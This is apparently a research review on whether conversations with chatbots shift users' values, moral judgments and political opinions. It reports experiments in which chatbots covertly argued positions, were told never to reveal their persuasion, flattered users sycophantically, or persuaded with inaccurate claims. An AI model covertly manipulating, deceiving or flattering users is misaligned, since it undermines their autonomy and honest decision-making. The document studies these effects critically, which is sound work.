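- An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wants to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wants him to study law for the sake of the family's reputation.
- A 23-year-old has signed a lease two hours from home, where he pays half the rent and does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

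AI appeared only in the second round. The researchers randomly assigned 50 people each to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, without telling them which one they had. All three chatbots had the same prompt, which described them as a "thinking partner", named no values, and instructed them not to argue for any values, recommend a course of action or settle the dilemma. Every conversation opened with the same prewritten message, which asked for the main things to consider. After that, participants typed what they liked and could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

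The remaining 50 people read a fixed AI-written text of about 350 words, also labeled a "thinking partner." The text restated the considerations in the request and added none. Because this control group also read AI output, the comparison measures what a live conversation adds to reading an AI's summary.

### How the questionnaire works

The questionnaire was the PVQ-RR, the revised version of Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 short portraits of people, three for each of the 19 narrower values on Schwartz's circle. One portrait quoted in *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values* (Hadar-Shoval, Asraf and colleagues, 2024) describes people who "think people should follow rules at all times". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Four of the six answers express some likeness, because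 most people find most values appealing.

Rahman and colleagues split the portraits into three blocks of 19, one for each value, so that nobody saw the same portrait twice. In a pilot with 100 people, scores from a single block correlated at 0.88 to 0.97 with scores from the whole questionnaire. Average scores still differed between blocks by up to 0.37 points, about as large as the effect the experiment later found. This shouldn't have produced a difference between the groups, because the researchers rotated the blocks the same way in each group and adjusted for them in the analysis.

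Each block gives four scores: openness to change (OC, the average of four portraits), self-enhancement (SE, three portraits), conservation (CO, five) and self-transcendence (ST, five). The main outcome combines them into one number:

personal focus = (4 × OC + 3 × SE) / 7 − (5 × CO + 5 × ST) / 10

The first fraction is the average rating of the seven portraits about a person's own interests, and the second is the average rating of the ten about relations with others. A score of zero means equal weight on personal and social values. Suppose a group of participants averages 4.5 for OC, 3.5 for SE, 4.0 for CO and 5.0 for ST. The first fraction is 28.5 / 7, or 4.07, and the second is 45 / 10, or 4.50. Personal focus is therefore 4.07 − 4.50 = −0.43, which leans slightly toward social values.

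Some people give high ratings to everything. The usual remedy, which *AI and My Values* (2026) also describes, is to subtract each person's average rating across all the portraits, so that the scores show relative importance. This does not change the personal-focus score. If the average rating is *m*, the first fraction falls by (4*m* + 3*m*) / 7 = *m* and the second by (5*m* + 5*m*) / 10 = *m*, so the difference between them stays the same.

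It does matter for the four separate scores. Say the group's average rating across all 19 portraits is 4.3, and that after a conversation its self-enhancement rating rises from 3.5 to 4.1 while every other rating stays put. The average rating then rises to 4.4:

| | Rating before | Minus 4.3 | Rating after | Minus 4.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.5 | +0.2 | 4.5 | +0.1 |
| Self-enhancement | 3.5 | −0.8 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
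| Conservation | 4.0 | −0.3 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| Self-transcendence | 5.0 | +0.7 | 5.0 | +0.6 |

Self-transcendence seems to have fallen, although nobody rated it any lower. Personal focus has risen from −0.43 to −0.17, with or without the subtraction.

### A shift towards success and status

All four groups started on the social side, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second round, personal focus had risen more in each chatbot group than in the control group:

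| Chatbot | Extra rise in personal focus | *d* | *p*, corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 points | 0.51 | 0.004 |
| Claude | 0.38 points | 0.46 | 0.008 |
| Gemini | 0.31 points | 0.37 | 0.020 |

The differences between the three chatbots could easily be due to chance. Claude's first replies were about twice as long as Gemini's, but the number of words people received did not predict how much their scores changed. After adjusting for each person's starting score, the three estimates were between 0.38 and 0.45.

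Self-enhancement rose by 0.54 to 0.59 points relative to the control group, which adds about 0.24 points to personal focus and accounts for more than half of the total shift. Each block measures self-enhancement as the average of only three portraits, one about achievement and two about power, so the typical change is between one and two steps on the six-point scale in total across the three.

Participants reported caring only slightly less about others. Their raw ratings of self-transcendence fell by at most 0.2 points, while their average rating across all values rose, as in the invented example. Their relative priorities still changed, in the pattern that Schwartz's theory predicts. Rahman and colleagues calculate that a turn around the circle accounts for at least 99% of the average change in each chatbot group. If self-enhancement had risen and the other three scores had not changed,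 the figure would have been about 67%.

Perhaps the conversation made people readier to answer "like me", as the rise in ratings suggests, but this can't explain much. It would raise self-enhancement more than self-transcendence, which was already near the top of the scale. But if every rating in the example moved a fifth of the way towards 6, self-enhancement would rise by half a point and personal focus by only 0.09. Self-transcendence would also have risen, and it didn't.

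The shift in questionnaire answers is harder to explain as a capability gain than a changed loan decision or a riskier pension choice would be. Someone who learns something new about a stranger's job offer has good reason to change their advice, but no obvious reason to see themselves as more interested in wealth or influence.

### One task later

In the third round, which used a new dilemma and no AI, differences from the control group ranged from −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none was significant. Rahman and colleagues compare this to a compass needle swinging back once a magnet is removed.

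Scores in the chatbot groups fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points between the second and third questionnaires, while the control group's rose by 0.11. The published changes imply that the chatbot groups still ended 0.2 to 0.3 points above their starting scores, and the control group about 0.2 points above its own. So part of the difference between the groups disappeared because the control group's score rose. Giving advice on three dilemmas of this kind may shift people somewhat towards personal focus, with or without a chatbot.

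The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest lasting effect. With 50 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.37 points between two chatbots, and comparisons with the control group can't have been much more precise. An effect half as large as the original one could have persisted without being detected.

It is also unclear why the shift faded. The whole session took a median of 29 minutes and the third round only about six, so the shift may have worn off quickly. But participants had read a new dilemma and written new advice in the meantime, which could have made them stop thinking about the previous one. Someone who closes a chatbot and then signs a contract has no such interruption, so the experiment provides little evidence about how long the shift would last in that case, and none about the next day.

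### Moving together without becoming alike

If everyone's values shift in the same direction by the same amount, people do not become more similar. Rahman and colleagues checked for convergence by measuring how far each person's profile of four scores was from the average of the rest of the group. They found no sign that people were converging on the same ranking of values. Right after the conversations, the rankings had, if anything, grown slightly further apart than in the control group.

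By the third round, the strength of people's priorities, meaning how far their four scores lay from their own average, varied less from person to person in the chatbot groups than in the control group. This was partly because variation had grown in the control group. The result is odd because it appeared only after the main effect had faded, and it needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

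The written advice did not converge either. Each participant's advice shared more words with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma, so people had clearly taken something from the exchange. But they rarely copied. The longest run of shared words averaged about one and a half words, excluding common words such as "the". How much a person borrowed did not explain how far their values moved.

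Participants rated the AI on seven measures, including quality, likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, the ratings explained 7.5% of the differences in how far people shifted, which was not significant. The control group liked its fixed text about as much as the others liked their chatbots. Users are therefore unlikely to notice the effect by asking themselves whether they trust the AI. The result doesn't rule out a role for trust, because one person's change between two 19-item questionnaires is a noisy measure that would be hard to predict from any rating.

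### Was it the AI?

Random assignment makes it likely that something about the second round caused the shift. It doesn't show which part of the conversation did so.

The chatbot groups spent longer on the round, with a median gap of 3.7 minutes. They also had to write at least a few messages, while the control group only read. Thinking harder about a dilemma might change anyone's priorities, with or without AI. In the experiments that Russo and colleagues reviewed, thinking about reasons had the opposite effect and raised self-transcendence, but those participants were thinking about the value itself, not about a stranger torn between a career and a relationship. A control group that spent the same few minutes thinking alone would settle this, but the experiment did not include one.

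The content also differed, since the fixed text was limited to considerations already in the request, while a live chatbot could raise new ones. For example, a chatbot could have pointed out that the 23-year-old can't support anyone once he is exhausted, an argument the control group never saw. The same argument might have worked just as well in the fixed text.

The control group read AI-written text, so the experiment can't show how people would have changed without any AI. It also had no group that talked to a person. A human thinking partner might have produced the same shift, since people in the donation experiment gave similar amounts after talking to an LLM and after talking to another participant.

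Finally, participants were advising strangers. At least two of the three requests came from young men whose families wanted a great deal from them, and a kind adviser might well tell such a person to put himself first. After five messages about what the writer wants out of life, the adviser might still have ambition in mind when answering the questionnaire. If so, the shift would result from sympathy for the writer. People facing a dilemma of their own might hold more firmly to what they already care about. But they might also talk for longer and reveal more, so Rahman and colleagues suspect that the effect could be larger for them.

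Other research makes it plausible that a chatbot can influence people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), spoken conversations with an LLM shifted people's opinions relative to a control group, even when the model wasn't instructed to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of simulated everyday conversations, found that LLMs use persuasive techniques unprompted, mostly by supplying information, and use more of them per reply than people on Reddit do.

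Rahman and colleagues also cite an experiment on US defence spending as evidence that a neutral chatbot can change preferences, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that people who talked to a neutral chatbot lowered their preferred spending by 0.25 points on an eight-point scale. That change was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot.

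### Why success and status?

Rahman and colleagues suggest that the chatbots passed on their own leanings. Earlier audits have found that commercial LLMs tend to express the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which place more weight on autonomy and achievement than most others. A shared cultural slant would explain why three models from different companies moved people in the same direction.

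Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, but LLMs usually rank achievement and power low. Hadar-Shoval and colleagues, whom the paper cites for this skew, gave the PVQ-RR to four models in 2023. All four put more weight than people do on universalism and self-direction, and less on achievement, power and security. Huang and colleagues gave an earlier version of the questionnaire to ten newer models and found a similar pattern, with self-direction, universalism and benevolence at the top and power, achievement and tradition at the bottom. If participants had simply absorbed these priorities, self-transcendence should have risen and self-enhancement fallen.

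Models may behave differently in a concrete dilemma than on a questionnaire. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the models moved from general statements to specific conflicts, power fell in relative priority in nine of the ten and benevolence rose in all ten, which makes the puzzle harder to explain.

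One study conflicts with the others. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts people from an international survey into five types and places current LLMs closest to the smallest type, which makes up about a tenth of the population and has extreme scores for power and high scores for self-direction. The study uses a different questionnaire from the others, which may explain the disagreement. On balance, the evidence is against the idea that chatbots lead people to value status because the chatbots value it themselves.

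A simpler possibility is that the conversations dwelt on the writer's own prospects, whatever values the models would express if asked. Salaries, scholarships and leases are concrete and easy to discuss, but there may be less to say about a partner's attachment to a city. Rahman and colleagues warn of this imbalance but did not measure how much of each conversation concerned each side of the dilemma. Researchers could use the transcripts to test this explanation. If emphasis is the cause, people whose chatbot talked mostly about the job should have shifted more than those whose chatbot talked mostly about the partner.

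### From a questionnaire to a decision

It is unknown whether the shift changed anybody's advice, because the researchers did not score which way the advice leaned. Participants wrote 200 pieces of advice in the second round, and each must have leaned towards taking the job or staying, or towards leaving home or not.

By a rough calculation, a shift of 0.38 points could change the decisions of about one person in six. Scores on the first questionnaire averaged about −0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.84. If scores follow a bell curve and everyone who scores above zero chooses the personal option, about a third of people would choose it before the shift and about half after it.

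The real figure is probably much lower, because people don't follow their questionnaire answers so closely. When Huang and colleagues had 47 Americans fill in a values questionnaire and then choose between actions in over a hundred dilemmas, the correlation between the priorities they reported and those reflected in their choices was only 0.41. Still, temporary shifts in values can affect behaviour. Russo and colleagues describe an experiment in which students were more likely to cooperate in a game after self-transcendence values were brought to mind, and more likely to compete after self-enhancement values were.

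The shift is most likely to change the choices of people who are nearly undecided and act at once, like the nurse if she signs her London contract the same afternoon. If she waits until morning, the shift may well be gone. Someone who strongly prefers one option would probably choose it anyway.

Repeated shifts could matter even if each one fades. Suppose the nurse asks a chatbot about the job, then about a course that would take up her weekends, then about whether her mother should move in. If each conversation makes her give more weight to her own advancement for fifteen minutes, and she decides within that time, her life will come to look like that of a more ambitious person, although her value hierarchy has not changed. This would not be value drift by the definition used here. This reasoning holds only if the effect is as strong the tenth time as the first, which nobody has tested. She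 might get used to the chatbot's emphasis and start to discount it.

Whether repeated shifts add up to a lasting one is a separate question. According to Russo and colleagues, lasting change is more likely when the experience is gradual and repeated and when people consciously reconsider what matters to them. One conversation about a stranger's problem involves little of either. But moving to another city or starting a new job can prompt people to reconsider. If a temporary shift led the nurse to move to London, her years there might change her values far more than the chatbot did.

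## Chatbots instructed to change moral and political views

Rahman and colleagues told their chatbots to take no side. Other researchers have told a chatbot which view to promote and then measured how much people's opinions changed. The majority view flipped in some of these experiments, while opinion shifted by about one percentage point in another. The experiments also differ in what they tried to change. People can change their verdict on a single case ("that manager did wrong"), their attitude to a policy, or a value that guides their judgement across many cases. Only a lasting change in such a value counts as value drift.

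### Advice on the trolley problem

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) tested in December 2022 whether ChatGPT's moral advice affects people. They asked it several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and it sometimes argued for and sometimes against. Participants read one of these answers and then judged a version of the trolley problem. In the "bridge" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Of those who had read ChatGPT's case for the sacrifice, 63% thought pushing the stranger was right, compared with 25% of those who had read its case against.

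Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice. Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 of 1,851 people who could correctly say who had advised them and what the advice was. The others may have skimmed the advice and been less swayed by it, so the figures probably overstate the effect on a casual reader.

A follow-up, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether the arguments mattered. The researchers removed the reasoning from some of the answers and left only the recommendation. They also told some of the 1,269 participants that the advice came from a "moral advisor" and not from ChatGPT. The table shows how many thought pushing the stranger was right:

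| Advice | Adviser in favour | Adviser against |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with reasons | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without reasons | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with reasons | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without reasons | 78% | 19% |

Advice without reasons changed participants' judgments as much as advice with reasons. Participants can't have learned much from a bare recommendation, so a gain in their ability to judge is an unlikely explanation. One sentence is also unlikely to have changed how much they valued human life. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas unpleasant and welcome any advice that helps them escape the dilemma. If so, the advice changed a verdict that people had trouble reaching, without changing their values. Krügel and colleagues also note that newer versions of ChatGPT recognise the trolley problem and no longer take a side.

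### Five-minute chats about wrongdoing

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate questionable behaviour in eight scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), and to rate how much punishment the person responsible deserved. In one scene, a manager promotes a poorly performing relative. In another, a father requires his son to become an airline pilot like him.

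In each of eight rounds, the participant rated a scene, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scene again. In four rounds, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. In the four control rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Forty-seven of the participants rated all eight scenes again 14 to 16 days later.

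If the first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, for example by pointing to foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a side at random. It had instructions never to reveal what it was doing.

| Chat | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
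|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot urged strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | Same 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot urged leniency | All 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated topic | Same 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Unrelated topic | All 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The strictness figures come from only 26 people because the other 21 never gave the persuasive chatbot a rating below 5 to work on.

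The persuasive chats clearly changed the ratings straight away, but persuasion may not have been the cause. In the control rounds, nobody spent five minutes thinking about the scene. The chatbot also nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, so an even-handed discussion might have had the same effect. For example, someone who rates the manager's conduct at 8 has probably already thought of the points against him and will mostly hear new ones in his favour. A chatbot that discussed the scene without taking a side would have been a better control.

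The title refers to moral values, but participants judged eight specific scenes. If a conversation had made someone care more about fairness, they would presumably also have wanted the manager punished more. But punishment ratings did not change significantly when the chatbot urged leniency. When it urged strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 after the chat and to 4.25 two weeks later, and only the two-week rating differed significantly from the initial one. Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot was instructed to change only judgments of immorality, and that people judge punishment partly by other standards. That could explain the result, but it also limits what the chatbot can have changed.

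A changed value should also affect cases that the chatbot never mentioned. The scenes of the manager with his relative and of a player who passes the ball only to close friends both concern favouritism. A participant who discussed only the first and came to see favouritism differently should also rate the second differently. The averages can't show this because the chatbot argued for strictness on some scenes and leniency on others, so any effects on the control scenes could cancel out. As another test, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice to military cadets, proposes repeating the advice across many dilemmas to see whether people adopt the adviser's moral outlook.

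### Did the ratings stay changed?

Regression to the mean, which may have affected the Polish colonoscopy results, could also explain the changes after two weeks. Extreme ratings drift back towards the average because someone who gives a 9 is more likely to have been pushed up by chance than down, and chance will probably not push as hard the next time. If *r* is the correlation between first and later ratings, the expected later rating is roughly:

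later rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

The first ratings of the 47 participants who came back averaged about 6.1. If first and later ratings had a correlation of 0.5, drift toward that average would by itself raise a rating of 3.19 to about 4.6 and lower one of 7.48 to about 6.8. The actual averages after two weeks were 4.67 and 6.81. Teng and colleagues don't report the correlation, so this rough calculation doesn't prove that drift caused the changes, but a correlation of 0.5 would not be unusual for single ratings two weeks apart.

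The control averages in the table can't rule this out, because they combine high ratings, which would drift down, with low ones, which would drift up, and the two movements largely cancel. The overall "persuasion index" has the same flaw. For persuaded scenes, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction as positive, and that direction was nearly always towards the middle. For control scenes, it counts upward movement as positive and downward movement as negative, wherever the rating started.

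To address the problem, Teng and colleagues split the control scenes into those with first ratings above 5 and those below. Between the first rating and the one straight after the chat, ratings of persuaded scenes changed significantly more than ratings of the matching controls in both directions, which resolves the problem well for the immediate effect.

To measure the two-week effect, Teng and colleagues compared ratings after the chat with those at follow-up. Ratings of highly rated control scenes fell (*p* = 0.005), while ratings that had already dropped after a chat about leniency did not change. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that the persuasion lasted despite the drift. But if the control ratings fell and the persuaded ratings did not, the gap the chat had opened was closing. The persuaded ratings would also have stayed flat if the chatbot's effect had faded while ordinary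 drift took its place.

Some of the effect may well have lasted, but this experiment doesn't establish that. The paper doesn't compare the total change, from first rating to follow-up, between persuaded scenes and control scenes with similar first ratings. A new experiment could test this better by choosing at random which way the chatbot argued, regardless of the first rating, so that drift would affect both directions equally. The ratings after the chat and at follow-up did not differ significantly, so the experiment also doesn't show that the effect grew, although the abstract suggests it did.

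*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) measured 400 people's willingness to accept that they might be wrong, and compared changes from the starting score between an AI dialogue and a control condition. The changes differed by about 0.4 standard deviations, both straight after the dialogue and 14 days later. So a conversation with an AI can apparently affect something broader than a single verdict, and the effect can last two weeks.

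### Biased suggestions while writing

People also encounter AI opinions in autocomplete tools. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Those whose writing assistant favoured one side wrote more in favour of that side and leaned further towards it in a later survey.

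Williams-Ceci and colleagues, a team that includes Jakesch, extended this work in two experiments published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another saw AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, which they could accept by pressing tab. A third read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without its help.

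People who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote unaided. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list, so new information probably isn't the whole explanation. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words. If most of these people disagreed with the AI from the start, the comparison may understate how much the AI influenced them.

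The second experiment, with 1,097 people, measured opinions weeks before the writing task. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those given biased suggestions moved towards the AI's position, while the control group did not. Most participants denied that the assistant had influenced them, and about three quarters called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

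These changes in attitude don't require a change in values. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had already selected which ideas they saw. A writer who cares equally about fairness and public safety could come to oppose the death penalty because every suggestion concerned wrongful convictions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead researcher, lists such one-sided attention as a possible explanation. She also suggests that people may infer their opinions from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. The experiments did not test these explanations or check whether the new attitudes lasted.

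The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards, but both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who got no warning. Mor Naaman, another of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped", in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that LLMs can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, this warning cut the change in beliefs by about half (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). A label that only identifies the chatbot as an AI seems to have no effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), support for a policy rose by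 12.6 points out of 100 without the label and by 13.1 with it.

The type of tool may explain the different results. Someone who knows that a chatbot is arguing a case can discount what it says, but someone who writes an essay with an AI tool may regard the finished text as their own opinion and see nothing to discount. The warnings were also worded differently, and nobody appears to have tested the same warning with both types of tool.

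### Eight weeks of covert argument

AI political persuasion looks powerful in short experiments, where researchers pay people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that tries to convince them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could have a similar effect in everyday use.

Researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks. A control group of 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. Another 1,422 got a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. The remaining 632 also kept the ordinary chatbot,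 but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI. All participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to raise UBI only when the conversation had already turned to a topic like jobs, taxes or poverty. It could do so once per conversation and had to make its case in one or two sentences.

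The researchers averaged the answers to three questions in the final survey into an index of support for UBI. They also calculated how many people would have switched sides in a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, counting neutral answers as votes against.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the index, in standard deviations | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
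| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The covert effect on the index was significant in the preregistered one-sided test, but its 95% interval just reaches zero. The one-point shift in votes could easily be due to chance.

Both models on the service could change people's opinions. In a separate test, a single conversation about universal basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other.

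The obvious explanation is that there was little "repeated exposure". After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of UBI. The researchers then added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics to everyone's home screen, which raised the share to 60% by the end. Over the eight weeks, only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person.

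Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who encountered the argument. Among those who completed the final survey, the secret instructions raised the share who had at least one conversation containing the argument by 51 percentage points. If the instructions affected opinions only through these conversations, the effect on the people reached is about 0.034 / 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the gap between the two.

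The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People who had the open conversation answered the survey immediately afterwards, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old. The covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. These groups were not random, because they depended on what people had chosen to talk about, but the pattern suggests that the effect of a passing remark soon fades.

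It remains unclear whether the effects of repeated persuasive conversations would add up. Participants whose earlier chats had offered many openings to bring up UBI had 1.9 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.8 for those whose chats had offered few, yet they were no more persuaded. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that the message was weak. But if each persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the overall effect, one more would have added only about 0.03 standard deviations, too little for this comparison to detect. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what a hundred such conversations would do, though it is good evidence that a discreet chatbot gets few chances to persuade.

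A chatbot that argued more often would also be easier to detect. People in the covert group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the service biased and to say it was trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. This makes it harder to accept the Hong Kong study's conclusion that its participants were unaware of the persuasion. Teng and colleagues inferred this because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but they never asked whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to change anyone's mind.

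### How long persuasion lasts

The 21-point shift is the largest political effect in the experiment, and nobody knows how long it lasted. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. They did follow up on an earlier pilot on the same service, in which they paid 4,423 people to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot that either played up the benefits or gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot initially moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and 0.03 after nine, when it was no longer statistically significant.

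Other follow-ups also show persuasion fading. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after one month. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest follow-up, in which 2,782 people were surveyed again five to ten months after a conversation about a British policy issue. Immediately after the conversation, agreement with the AI's side was 12.9 points higher on a 100-point scale than after a non-political chat. Months later, the difference was 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3).

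That remaining difference is carry-over, but people may have carried over new beliefs rather than new values. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write as slowly and briefly as a human debater, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than trained debaters. Across all the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasion. Someone who opposes a policy because it seems too expensive may support it after hearing lower figures, without caring any less about public money. If the figures are right, that is a capability gain. But inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, so some people will have changed their minds because of false claims.

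The social media pilot fits this explanation. Participants who had talked to the one-sided chatbot became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people's mental health, or that scientists consider social media harmful. But their support for banning social media for under-16s did not change significantly.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether the AI could persuade people to give money away. Participants it tried to persuade donated 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than participants who had talked about something else. When the researchers offered them another chance to donate about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect any effect.

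## Weeks of chatbot use and whom people turn to for advice

Eight weeks of covert arguments from Velez and colleagues' chatbot hardly changed users' political views. But a chatbot that doesn't argue for any position may still change its users over time, because they can take their problems to it instead of to other people. The nurse, who would once have phoned a friend about the London job, might stop doing so after a few weeks of asking a chatbot first. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 followed people through days or weeks of such conversations and then measured whom they wanted to confide in.

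### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its users even when agreement isn't warranted. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied one form of it, in which the chatbot actively affirms the user's views and reasoning. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o. The neutral one presented several perspectives, and a second pass through the model removed any remaining flattery from its replies. The challenging one questioned people's reasoning.

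Participants with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, which the researchers had built around doubtful plans, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that flattery could do some harm. Each week they rated, on a seven-point scale, how inclined they were to take personal problems to their chatbot and to close friends and family. They still rated friends and family higher, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one (*d* = 0.19).

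That figure compares two chatbots and does not measure a change over time. The first survey asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, but the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own chatbot, so the trial has no proper baseline. The group without a chatbot didn't take the weekly surveys. The difference also appeared early and persisted, whereas a gradual change in what people value should have made it grow. So people were more willing to confide in a flattering chatbot than a neutral one, but the trial can't show that three weeks of use drew anyone away from their friends.

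Feeling understood seems to be the main attraction. In a statistical analysis of possible routes, it accounted for 59% of the difference between the two chatbots, compared with 48% for how helpful the conversations seemed and 34% for good mood. The routes overlap, so the shares add up to more than 100%. How understood people felt was not randomised, so those who already liked confiding in the chatbot may have felt more understood for that reason. Still, a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues supports this explanation. After 500 people tried all three chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. These people were more likely than the others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

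### A month of daily conversations

A trial with OpenAI did record people's preferences before and after 28 days of ChatGPT use. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences*, report that 981 people talked to the chatbot for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned the topic (personal, non-personal or anything the participant liked) and whether people typed or used one of two voice modes. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had already used the same trial to study loneliness and dependence. Because both papers describe the same people, they can't independently confirm each other.

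On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick both a chatbot and a human.

| Assigned topic | Chatbot, day 1 | Chatbot, day 28 | Human, day 1 | Human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
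| All participants | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

The trial had no group without AI, but the non-personal group can serve as a comparison. Its participants also opened ChatGPT every day, and their preferences barely changed, so familiarity with the program alone does not explain the shift. Compared with this group, the other two groups became significantly more likely to choose a chatbot, but only the personal group became significantly less likely to choose a human.

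The first column shows that the groups already differed on day one, when nearly a third of the personal group chose a chatbot, compared with a fifth of the non-personal group. Random assignment would very rarely produce such a gap if the groups were about the same size, but dropout could. The analysis covers 981 of the 1,911 people who completed the first survey, and people who disliked telling a chatbot about their lives may have been more likely to drop out of the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjust for the starting preference, but this only partly solves the problem. People who stay because they enjoy such conversations are also the most likely to want more of them.

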